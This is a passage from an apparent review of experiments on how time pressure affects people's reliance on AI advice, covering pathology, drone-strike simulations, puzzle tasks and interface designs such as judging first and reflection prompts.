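*Raising the Stakes* (2025) gives another reason not to expect too much from extra time alone. People who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice, but also more correct advice. They deferred to wrong advice slightly more when the stakes were higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants chose how long to spend, so the times may partly reflect how difficult they found each case. Still, the pattern is consistent with longer thought making people more independent of the machine without making them much better at recognising its errors.

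### Less time to change one's mind

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to work on a problem before giving their own answer and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final answer. The problems involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many items were in a picture.

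The effect of limiting the first period depended on the task. In the second period, participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple theory of automation bias. They also tended to stick to their initial answers.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, points to anchoring as an explanation for results like this. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first answer one encounters. On this account, people may lack the time to move away from whichever answer they had first, whether it was the machine's recommendation or their own judgement.

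The luggage experiments fit this idea only loosely. Anchoring would lead us to expect hurried people in the judgement-first experiment to stick with their hasty first judgement, but the machine's advice seems to have protected them from the effects of hurry. One difference is that Rieger and Manzey limited the time for inspecting the image, which is more like Cao's first period than the second. A second opinion may help after a hurried look if there is still time to consider it.

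How often people follow the AI also doesn't measure how well they follow it. A longer second period helps if they use it to accept good suggestions, but not if they use it to abandon correct answers.

How a deadline affects compliance depends on the quality of the advice. For the master's thesis *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) asked 74 people to judge patterns resembling QR codes, with advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human expert and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. With enough time, participants tended to go against the 60%-accurate AI. Time pressure reduced this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on the 80%-accurate AI. When participants thought the advice came from a human, time pressure made them agree more only if the advice was 80% accurate.

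In a task with two possible answers, advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than guessing, so a general bias against it is hard to justify. Here, time pressure may have stopped people from being too suspicious. An experimenter who measured only agreement with the AI would see it rise and might conclude that the deadline had caused overreliance.

### Pathologists under a countdown

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages with and without AI. The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the images and no time limit for the others. Unlike people who judge hotel reviews for a small bonus, pathologists are trained in their task and have reason to care about the result.

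Pathologists normally make a quick estimate of the share of tumour cells in a sample, because counting every cell would take too long. Some genetic tests need a share of at least 25%. If a pathologist judges that a sample meets this limit when it doesn't, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. They recorded an overturned judgement when an expert's initial, unaided estimate was correct, the AI's estimate was wrong, and the expert changed to a wrong estimate after seeing it. This happened in 19 of 280 assisted estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it.

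Those equal counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the margin of error for the difference between the two rates is about plus or minus 4 percentage points if we treat the estimates as independent. The true rate under time pressure could be 50% higher than the rate without it, or much lower. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

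The countdown did change how much weight the experts gave the AI. The usual measure of this is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The weight is negative if the person moves away from the advice and greater than 1 if they move past it.

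Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction. In the example, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), which is again 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference.

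The second formula keeps the measure between 0 and 1 but hides the direction of movement. If the pathologist went from 20% down to 10% after the AI suggested 40%, the first formula would give −0.5. The second would give 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, which looks like mild reliance on the AI's advice even though the pathologist moved away from it.

The measure also counts ordinary inconsistency as reliance. The experts made their first estimates two weeks before the assisted ones, and few people would give the same number twice. If an expert ignored the AI's 40% but happened to say 24% instead of 20%, reliance would be 4 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.2. Hurried estimates may vary more, which would raise the measure even if time pressure did not increase the AI's influence.

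In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues reanalysed the data in two ways. They first removed the cases in which the expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate were identical, because the formula can't handle them. Reliance then rose from 0.48 to 0.54. They also used a statistical model to predict each final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's. Under pressure, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

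This second method correctly accounts for the direction of movement, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of inconsistency. If a hurried first estimate reflects the expert's view less accurately, the model will give it less weight and may give the AI's advice more. Because the methods agree, a real increase in reliance is more likely, though its size remains uncertain.

#### Whether the extra reliance was a mistake

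Giving half the weight to an equally good adviser is sensible, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel out some of their errors. If one estimate gets worse, the other should get more weight. When the experts worked without AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.55 to 15.29 percentage points. Suppose that the AI's typical error was also 13.55 points and was unrelated to theirs. The best weight on the AI would then be 0.50 for an unhurried expert, and for a hurried one:

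15.29² ÷ (15.29² + 13.55²) = 0.56

This is close to the increase that Rosbach and colleagues observed. The calculation shows that a rise from 0.49 to 0.55 need not reflect a bias. But it assumes a particular accuracy for the AI, so it doesn't prove that the experts behaved optimally.

An ideal expert would also vary the weight given to the AI's estimates from image to image. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Experts gave its poorer estimates less weight but failed to disregard them.

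The modest increase in reliance helps explain why the number of overturned judgements didn't change. If the expert and the AI are 20 points apart, raising reliance from 0.49 to 0.55 moves the final estimate by only 1.2 points, which will rarely push it across the 25% line. An experiment that records only yes-or-no decisions can miss a change in influence that shows up when people give numbers.

Rosbach and colleagues also found that the overturned judgements were further from the truth under pressure, with an average error of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. They conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. However, each average comes from just 19 cases, which they considered too few for a significance test, and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives a difference of about 1.3 standard errors,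 which chance could easily produce.

The AI seems to have offset the effect of time pressure on everyday accuracy. Experts with AI assistance had an average error of 12.2 points under the countdown, compared with 13.55 points for experts with neither assistance nor a time limit. The assisted round always came second, so practice may have contributed, although the two-week gap between rounds should have limited this.

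#### Experience and agreement

The experiment also recorded the pathologists' experience and confidence. Rosbach and colleagues divided them into four groups by experience, from less than 5 years in the field to more than 15. Each step up went with a drop of 0.06 in reliance, so the model predicts a gap of 0.18 between the least and most experienced groups. That is three times the effect of the countdown, but only two of the experts had less than 5 years' experience.

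Experts who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence while working with AI may intensify dependence on it. Reliance could equally raise confidence, since people may feel surer of an answer because it is close to the machine's. Either way, an organisation can't use a reviewer's confidence as proof that they checked the advice.

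Counting overturned judgements leaves out cases where the expert was wrong from the start. Suppose a sample contains 15% tumour cells, the expert says 30%, and the AI says 32%. The AI has overturned nothing, but the expert now has a reason to stop doubting a wrong answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025) studied such false confirmation, also with 28 pathology experts, and found that experts aligned more closely with the AI when its estimate mirrored their mistake.

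Time pressure appeared to weaken this effect. Perhaps hurried experts paid less attention to whether the AI agreed with them, but the finding doesn't establish the reason. This is evidence against the idea that a deadline strengthens every bias in the same way.

### Cadets and simulated drone strikes

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied the question in a military setting in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided.

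An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios, where enemies were present and no civilians were at risk, and clearly wrong in others. The hardest were moral dilemmas, in which attacking would eliminate enemies but might harm civilians, while holding back might endanger allied troops. After each decision, participants saw a good or bad outcome and rated how responsible they felt, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

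Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these percentages. In the clear cases, the attack rates were so close to 100% or 0% that there was little room for any effect.

Participants felt less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. Their average responsibility rating was 69.1 with the AI and 75.2 without it, and 70.8 with a 4-second limit and 73.3 with a 15-second limit. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3. These drops are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale.

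Salatino and colleagues argue that the lower ratings support the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. Their data on choices don't show this, because the paper does not report how often participants followed the AI or how often it was wrong. The share of attacks is a poor measure of reliance, since it would stay the same if hurried participants deferred to the AI in three more cases where it recommended an attack and three more where it recommended restraint. The dilemmas also have no agreed right answer, so no recommendation in them can be called wrong.

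The ratings also do not show that the deadline's effect depended on the AI. The figures for 4 and 15 seconds combine decisions with and without a recommendation. If people felt less responsible because they were relying on the AI, the deadline should have lowered their ratings more when they had its recommendation, but Salatino and colleagues report no such difference. People with only 4 seconds to decide may simply believe, with some justification, that they had less control.

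Both the AI and the deadline slightly reduced people's feeling of responsibility. This still matters for oversight, because armies often keep a human in the decision so that somebody will take responsibility for it. The experiment does not show whether people who feel less responsible also check less carefully.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in more than the number of seconds:

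| Experiment | Time limits | What the person had first | Result with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, first experiment | 4.5 or 9 s | Advice | Worse performance with and without the machine |
| Rieger and Manzey, second experiment | 4.5 or 9 s | Own inspection | Worse performance only without the machine |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 s | Advice | Worse performance, no greater dependence |
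| Cao and colleagues | Less or more time to weigh advice | Own answer | Less following of the AI |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 s or no limit | Own answer | Lower accuracy, no clear change in reliance |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 s or no limit | Own estimate, two weeks earlier | More weight on the AI, as many overturned judgements |
| Salatino and colleagues | 4 or 15 s | Own review of the scenario | Lower felt responsibility, no reported change in attacks |

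Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers read each other's work. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments as evidence that people rely less on a machine when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues cite them in support of the worry about overreliance. Performance data alone can't show which reading is right.

*Offloading Score* (2026) goes further and refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. The studies it cites in support include Haduong and Smith, who found no effect of pressure on reliance in their models. The paper uses this supposed effect to test a new measure of how much people rely on AI when they write software. Twenty people had one hour for a task and twenty had four, and the measure was supposed to give the one-hour group higher scores. But if time pressure doesn't always increase reliance,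 the result of this test may not show whether the measure is any good.

Some evidence suggests that deadlines can make people worse at overseeing automated advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* found more overreliance in hurried people who saw the advice first, and Salatino and colleagues cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. The effect of a deadline depends on how well the person can do alone in the time available, compared with the machine.

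That comparison explains much of the pattern. Rice's participants had very little time and a highly reliable aid, so depending on it more made sense. In the mouse-window experiment, people did slightly better without their aid, even in a hurry, and time pressure didn't make them depend on it more. The pathologists and their AI seem to have been more evenly matched, and under pressure the pathologists gave its advice modestly more weight. People may be responding to how well they think they can do on their own. This becomes dangerous when the machine's errors are concentrated in a few unusual cases, because its overall record is then a poor guide to the case on the screen.

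The order of advice probably matters as well, but these experiments don't isolate it because they also changed the task, the participants and the time limits. The anchoring account fits Cao's results well and the luggage results less well, and it hasn't had a fair test against the simpler idea that people turn to whichever source they think is better.

#### Countdowns and caseloads

Most of these experiments set a separate time limit for each case. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists don't normally work this way. Their deadlines come from the number of specimens they have to get through, so they can save time on easy slides and spend it on difficult ones, which a limit on each case prevents. People with a large caseload could therefore be better at catching errors than experiments with such limits suggest.

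They could also be worse. A reviewer with a full queue may assume that cases where the machine's advice looks plausible are easy, and those will include its most convincing mistakes. Reviewers also get tired over a long shift, whereas the mouse-window experiment lasted about an hour and the hotel review task about half an hour. A 10-second countdown imitates event-driven time pressure better than the workload-driven kind that hospitals and offices mostly have.

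The automated aids used in experiments also make mistakes far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Haduong and Smith's AI was wrong in half of the cases and the luggage aid in 15%, and participants in both experiments knew that errors would happen. If a system is wrong once in a thousand cases, a hurried reviewer may stop looking for errors long before one appears, and an experiment with 24 or 240 cases is too short to show this.

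#### The trials of 2026

Recent experiments have not settled the matter. In one described by the University of Chicago, people had 10 or 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay, with access to a language model at different stages. The experiment is useful for studying how people think with AI, but participants did not have to accept or reject a single recommendation in a few seconds.

In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a registered trial at Clemson University, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) planned to have 400 people each complete up to 90 tasks counting objects in pictures. The AI's recommendations are right two-thirds of the time. Each correct answer earns 25 cents, and each wrong answer costs 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Even with the largest penalty, a participant who always followed the AI would gain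 about 4 cents per task on average.

Everyone in the trial works under a time limit, but the researchers vary the penalty for mistakes, not the limit. Their results can show whether people value advice more when mistakes carry a larger penalty, but not whether a shorter deadline makes them follow it more. The registry entry lists an end date of 7 October 2026 and has no results yet.

The design has a feature that would be worth copying: participants press one button to see the AI's recommendation and another to enter it as their answer, so researchers can distinguish looking at advice from adopting it. An experiment that also randomized the time limit and the order of advice and judgement, and separately recorded people's unaided answers, could show whether hurried people consult the AI more, defer to it more, or just do the task less well. It would need many more wrong recommendations than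 the 38 overturned judgements in the pathology data, and enough correct ones that participants don't give up on the AI.

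## Experiments on aids that make people stop and think

A radiologist who has to write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's label spends extra time on every scan, including the many that the software gets right. Every aid that makes people stop and think takes extra time, and how much depends on what the person has to do.

Judging a case before seeing the machine's advice can take as long as doing the task alone. A forced wait requires no work from the person, because the screen withholds the advice, or the button for accepting it, for a set number of seconds. The designer knows how long the wait will be but not whether the person will spend it thinking about the case. A question may take two seconds to read but ten minutes to answer if the answer is in another department's files. Reading the machine's reasons can mean glancing at a highlighted patch on a scan or working through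 a paragraph. A checklist takes the combined time of its items.

*Reflective Computing* (2026) examines twelve AI systems that help people make decisions or write, and concludes that those that slow people down usually impose the pause. All twelve scored zero for inviting people to reflect. An imposed pause is useful because a busy reviewer can't skip it, but it would also delay a pilot who has only four seconds left to act.

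### Cognitive forcing

Psychologists often contrast fast, habitual thinking with slower, analytical thinking. A cognitive forcing function is a feature of a task that interrupts habitual thinking so that analytical thinking can start. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such features for AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. One design made participants decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked. Other participants got the advice and an explanation straight away, or worked without AI.

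The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, according to *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025). Participants also found these designs more mentally demanding and liked them less. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) points out that the most effective designs were the least popular. An organisation that lets its staff choose the version they prefer could easily end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

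People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited more from these aids than others did. This is a little discouraging, because reviewers who dislike such thinking are presumably the most likely to accept advice without checking it.

A forced wait can work only if people use the extra time well, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people with more time were less anchored to an AI's advice and drew more on their own knowledge. In a study of clinical annotation by Levy and colleagues, people spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on those cases than on the others. They may have sensed that something was odd without knowing the right answer.

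Buçinca's participants had no deadline. Under a deadline, a person might rush the first judgement to leave time for the advice, or might never get to the advice.

### Judging first with a clock on the screen

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Unlike the luggage researchers, they randomly assigned people within a single experiment to see the advice either before or after making their own judgment.

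Participants played doctors treating sick aliens, each with a list of symptoms and its own rules for choosing a medicine. In one puzzle, an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquillisers. Low blood pressure was not listed, so participants had to infer it from brain fog using another rule. The best medicine accounted for the most symptoms and scored 1 point. A second medicine that fitted the rules but accounted for fewer symptoms scored half a point.

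The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so someone who always accepted its advice would average 0.70 points. The AI also gave a reason, such as the low blood pressure, which the participant could check against the rules. Swaroop and colleagues defined overreliance as giving the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

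The time pressure came from two clocks on the screen. One counted down to the end of the shift, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers while participants could still answer. People who judged first got another 20 recommended seconds to consider the AI's advice, while people who saw the advice first got no extra time. Only the end of the shift was a hard deadline, and it applied whether or not the clocks were visible.

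In the first experiment, 159 people each worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks visible in every other shift. In the second, 316 people each worked a single 20-minute shift, with or without clocks.

| | Advice first | Judgement first | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1, clocks visible** | | | |
| Time per puzzle | 39 s | 56 s | Yes |
| Overreliance | 56% | 42% | No |
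| Average score | 0.72 | 0.75 | No |
| **Experiment 2, no clocks** | | | |
| Time per puzzle | 76 s | 79 s | No |
| Overreliance | 41% | 36% | No |
| Average score | 0.77 | 0.79 | No |
| **Experiment 2, clocks visible** | | | |
| Time per puzzle | 41 s | 55 s | Yes |
| Overreliance | 59% | 44% | Yes |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.76 | No |

In the first experiment, the gap of 14 percentage points in overreliance between people who saw advice first and people who judged first was not significant in the individual comparisons. The only significant gap was between people who judged first and a third group, who got a random mix of advice first, judgement first and no advice. The clocks did not significantly increase overreliance among people who saw advice first in this experiment either.

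One reason may be that participants who began without clocks sped up once the clocks appeared and stayed fast after the clocks were removed. This blurred the comparison between timed and untimed shifts, so Swaroop and colleagues separated the two in the second experiment. In that experiment, when the advice came first, the clocks significantly raised overreliance, from 41% to 59%. Among people who judged first, it rose only from 36% to 44%.

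#### What the extra seconds bought

In the second experiment, with clocks visible, people took 14 seconds longer per puzzle when they judged it before seeing the AI's advice than when they saw the advice first. In 100 puzzles, the AI would make about 40 bad recommendations. People who saw the advice first would follow about 24 of them, and people who judged first would follow about 18. Judging first would therefore take 1,400 extra seconds and avoid about 6 bad recommendations, or nearly four minutes for each one avoided.

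Four minutes is well spent if it stops a bad recommendation from leading to the wrong cancer treatment, but it is a long time if patients are waiting in a corridor. In a 20-minute shift at these speeds, a person who sees advice first gets through about 29 aliens and earns about 22 points, while a person who judges first gets through about 22 aliens and earns about 17. The person who sees advice first also makes more mistakes in total, so which of them is the better doctor depends on what happens to the seven additional aliens that the slower person doesn't reach.

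The drop in overreliance also did little for accuracy. If everyone who avoided a bad recommendation had found the best medicine instead, the average score would have risen by about 0.045. It rose by only 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Some people may have replaced one wrong answer with another, or rejected good advice as well.

A firm deadline would probably have made judging first look worse. The reported margins of error imply that people's average times per puzzle had a standard deviation of roughly 20 seconds in the judgement-first group and about 14 seconds in the advice-first group. If those averages followed a bell curve, about 40% of the judgement-first group averaged more than 60 seconds, compared with less than 10% of the advice-first group. People would have hurried more if the screen had gone blank at zero, so fewer would have run out of time than these figures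 suggest. But more of the judgement-first group than of the advice-first group would still have run out of time, and some of them would never have seen the advice.

#### Who benefits from judging first

Swaroop and colleagues also divided participants into two equal groups according to how often they followed bad advice. Participants' behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half, so overreliance seems fairly stable in a person over at least 20 minutes.

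Under time pressure, making a judgment before seeing the advice raised the more compliant group's scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. On easy puzzles it only slowed them down. The less compliant group did about as well on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first, and they were faster. A system could therefore show advice immediately to most people and withhold it only when someone who tends to accept all advice faces a difficult case.

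The analysis was exploratory, and its figures come only from people who got the random mix, probably a few dozen of them under time pressure. Skipping the check on easy cases also requires the system to identify which cases are hard, and the check would matter most on hard cases that the system wrongly rated as easy.

Showing advice only some of the time may also make people rely on it more. Without time pressure, people in the mixed group followed bad advice that came first more often than people who always saw advice first. The researchers call this a scarcity effect. They did not find it under time pressure, perhaps because hurried people were already relying heavily on the AI.

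The alien puzzles were unfamiliar and put everything a participant needed on one screen. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliarity may already have made people think analytically, leaving less room for a forcing function to help. A doctor reading the fortieth scan of the day is more likely to be working from habit, so judging first might help more there. But experts who have already put effort into their own answer may pay less attention to the machine's, according to a study by Fogliato and colleagues that the paper cites. That study also found no difference in time between the two orders, so judging first does not always add 14 seconds.

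### Showing more of the machine's reasoning

A designer can also give people something to check the advice against, instead of making them work before they see it. Tatasciore and Loft tested this with time limits of 12 and 25 seconds. Participants used the advice more accurately when they could see more of the system's reasoning, but this did not remove the harm from the shorter limit.

Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it is correct, as they did in several experiments that Fischer and colleagues cite. An explanation is most useful to a hurried person when they can check it quickly. For example, a reader told "The alien has low blood pressure" has to look up only one rule to see whether it supports the claim. A chart of the ten factors that most influenced a prediction may only make the prediction look more scientific.

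Some designs turn the explanation into a question. For example, the system asks whether a headache means that a patient has flu, instead of stating that the patient has flu because of the headache. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, this helped people judge whether an argument was logically valid. Another design presents evidence for and against a diagnosis without recommending one. Doctors liked being made to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but their accuracy hardly improved. This is worrying for oversight because a confident reviewer has less reason to recheck a decision.

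*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting advice. When the interface displayed the AI's confidence, people got better at following correct advice and dismissing incorrect advice. Questions from the AI made decisions more accurate but made people worse at judging when to rely on the advice. Asking users for feedback, which the designers hoped would make them reflect, improved neither their accuracy nor their judgment of when to rely on the advice.

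Of these, a confidence rating seems best suited to a short time window, because a person can read a number in about a second. It helps only if the rating is lower when the machine is wrong. A system that rated its worst mistakes at 99% confidence would mislead a hurried reviewer.

### Reflection machines

A reflection machine is a separate program that presents users with questions about a decision made with automated advice. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) proposed one for decisions about treating chronic low back pain. Doctors at a Dutch clinic already used software to predict which patients with this condition would benefit from surgery.

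They illustrate the need for it with a 40-year-old man who had been in pain for more than a year. The pain spread to both legs after he walked 500 metres and went away when he rested. The software estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy. His back pain persisted. A physiotherapist on the programme eventually suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal, and a scan confirmed it. Three months after surgery he had no symptoms.

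A question about stenosis at the first appointment might have saved him a long detour. But the right question is easy to think of after the diagnosis, and asking it might send many other patients for scans they don't need. The surgeon also had plenty of time compared with someone making a split-second decision, but didn't think to ask.

#### How the question is chosen

In the proposal, the surgeon first sees the patient's information and the software's recommendation, and leans towards a treatment. The reflection machine receives the same information and, optionally, data on the surgeon's behaviour, such as time spent on the case. It then looks for the weakest evidence for the planned treatment, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a missing test that could have changed the recommendation. It turns what it finds into a question for the surgeon, who then keeps or changes the decision.

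Haselager and colleagues were building on an earlier prototype that handled two medical and two legal cases, each with four possible answers. It displayed a single question after every decision, whether the person had followed the advice or not. To choose the question, it used a table of how strongly each symptom is associated with each diagnosis. One part of the program compared the person's diagnosis with the case description roughly like this:

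match = 1 − (sum of differences ÷ 2n)

Here n is the number of symptoms that the table links to the diagnosis. In an example with invented numbers, a doctor chooses flu, which the table links to fever at 0.8 and coughing at 0.6. The patient has a cough, which counts as 0.5, but definitely no fever, which counts as −0.7. The differences are 1.5 for fever and 0.1 for coughing, so the match is 1 − (1.6 ÷ 4), or 0.6. Fever is the biggest mismatch, so it is the best candidate for a question beginning "Did you consider the following?" If no factor looked doubtful enough, the program could ask "Are you sure?" instead.

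Another part of the program compared the person's answer with the recommendation and produced a question only when the two differed. It could not alert someone who had accepted bad advice, and its question would tend to push anyone who disagreed towards the recommendation. A designer who wants to reduce overreliance therefore needs a question based on the evidence in the case, like the one about fever.

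The researchers ran the prototype 50 times with different random values in the table. This showed that a simple program could produce questions that varied with the person's answer, but not that the questions were useful. The cases had no agreed correct answers, so an experiment with them couldn't have counted mistakes. A pilot with 20 people found no clear effect on their sense of control over their decisions.

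The prototype's builders worried that people would get used to similar questions and stop responding to them. They suggested asking only when someone seemed not to have thought enough, for instance because they had decided very quickly. A quick decision is a sensible trigger for questioning a tired reviewer, but a poor one for an expert who recognises a familiar case at a glance. Everyone decides quickly under time pressure, so the system would interrupt people most often when they had little time to answer.

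#### What clinicians thought of it

The back pain system now exists as a prototype, described in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026). The prototype is a copy of the clinic's software with five added questions. The researchers showed it to six spine specialists.

The specialists generally thought the questions wouldn't help them much. Some concerned things they always considered, such as previous surgery, and others concerned factors they thought less important, such as the patient's age. They saw some value in reminders for when they were less focused, such as at the end of the day. They also thought the questions could help less experienced colleagues understand the software. For instance, it lowers its prediction for patients who have had surgery before, but an operation 20 years ago may hardly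 matter.

Six interviews can't show whether the questions would change anyone's decisions. Specialists may also underestimate how often they need a reminder, since people don't notice what they overlook. Still, their reaction shows that good questions are hard to write. They wanted questions that went beyond their normal reasoning but were answerable and not too demanding.

The five questions would take very different amounts of time. A doctor can answer "How confident are you about your decision?" in a moment, without looking at the case again. Another question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", a change that would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from about 23% to 46%. Answering that seriously requires a conversation with the patient. The quickest questions may also be the easiest to answer without much thought.

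Fischer and colleagues also used a language model to write the questions. A few of these mentioned information that wasn't in the data, such as haemoglobin levels. A doctor with time to spare would recognise the mistake and move on, but a hurried one might spend the remaining time looking for the results of a test that was never ordered.

Neither group claims that reflection machines are ready for urgent decisions. Haselager and colleagues accept that the questions take time and effort, and want future trials to measure decision times as well as accuracy. In their 2026 paper, Fischer and colleagues leave the effect of time constraints to future work. Their earlier paper sorts useful questions into ten types, on matters such as missing data, alternative treatments and the patient's preferences. It does not test whether any of these questions improves decisions.

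### Whether a short prompt is worth it

A short prompt can take much less time than a full first judgement, which is the best argument for using one. If a pilot is about to follow a checklist for a failed engine, asking "Which engine?" might prevent the shutdown of a healthy one. The question takes very little time because the pilot only has to look at evidence that is already in front of them. By contrast, a prompt to "consider alternatives" starts a search with no obvious end.

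Prompts can irritate users as well as slow them down. An orthopaedic surgeon and a researcher who commented on the ten types of question told Fischer and colleagues that questions should help and not irritate. Irritated users can answer without thinking, so an unpopular prompt may take up their time without making them reflect. Fischer says it is not yet known how often a system can ask questions before it becomes a nuisance.

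Repeating a question may be worse than asking it once. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI agent that guided people through a period of reflection. When participants hesitated over a decision, the agent asked them again, and the more often it asked, the more doubt they reported afterwards. A group that answered the same questions in a journal did not have this problem. The paper recommends asking for a decision once and accepting "I'm not sure" as an answer.

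That link may partly run the other way, because people with more doubts would hesitate more and so get more requests. The participants were also making their own choices, whereas some extra doubt could be useful to people checking a machine's advice. But the recommendation seems right for oversight too. If a reviewer can't decide a case in the time available, the software should let them say so and pass it on, where the situation allows, instead of pressing for an answer.

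Prompts that appear on every case are also likely to become routine. If a machine makes one error in every 100 recommendations and a reviewer sees 300 cases a day, about 297 of the day's prompts will appear alongside correct advice. The reviewer will soon learn that they can safely ignore the prompts.

Prompting less often would help if the system can pick out the right cases. It could prompt reviewers only when its confidence is low or important data are missing. It could also record the reviewer's first judgement and interrupt only if it differs from the system's advice. This method would save a lot of time but miss every case where the reviewer and the system make the same mistake.

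A prompt can also lead people to abandon correct decisions. *Engaging with AI* warns that questions may lead to too much scrutiny, and Fischer and colleagues note that a leading question could steer someone towards a bad choice. A reflection machine that looks for the weakest evidence behind a decision can nearly always find something to question, even when the decision is right. As the cost-benefit test showed, when a machine's advice is highly accurate, even a small rise in wrongly rejected advice could outweigh the errors caught.

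Researchers therefore need to measure what people do with both good and bad advice. Fischer and colleagues instead propose a questionnaire about how people reach decisions, with items such as whether the system helped them compare options. The answers could help designers find out why a tool works, but they can't show that it does, since the doctors who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis valued the experience without becoming much more accurate.

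### Below ten seconds

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had much longer than a few seconds:

| Aid | Shortest time limit tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | 4.5 s to inspect an image (Rieger and Manzey) | The short limit hurt only people without advice |
| Reading the machine's reasoning | 12 s (Tatasciore and Loft) | Better use of advice, but time pressure still did harm |
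| Forced wait | No deadline (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less overreliance |
| Reflection machine's question | No deadline | No measured effect on decisions |
| Checklist before accepting advice | None of these experiments tested one | Unknown |

Of these aids, only judging first has been tested with a time limit under ten seconds. That limit, 4.5 seconds, covered only the inspection, so people had more time for the final decision. A driver with two seconds to brake has no time to make a first decision, receive a recommendation and decide again.

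A forced wait makes little sense when the situation sets the deadline, because it uses up time the person needs for thinking. Even a simple question can take too long to read. One 34-word question in the back pain prototype asks whether a patient's age of 47 is relevant and explains that the software treats 50 as a warning threshold. At four words a second, a doctor would need more than eight seconds to read it before starting to think about the answer.

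When a person has only a few seconds to act, a prompt would have to be two or three words long and direct them to something they could check at a glance, such as "Check altitude". A prompt that short works more like another alert than a question, and the person has no time to consider whether that alert is right either.

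## Simulator studies and reaction-time standards in cars and aircraft

An automated car that reaches the limit of what it can handle signals the driver to take over, often with a chime and a message on a display. The driver has to look up, get hands and feet to the controls, work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or steer, and do it well. Drivers can have their hands and feet on the controls long before they understand the situation and have chosen a response.

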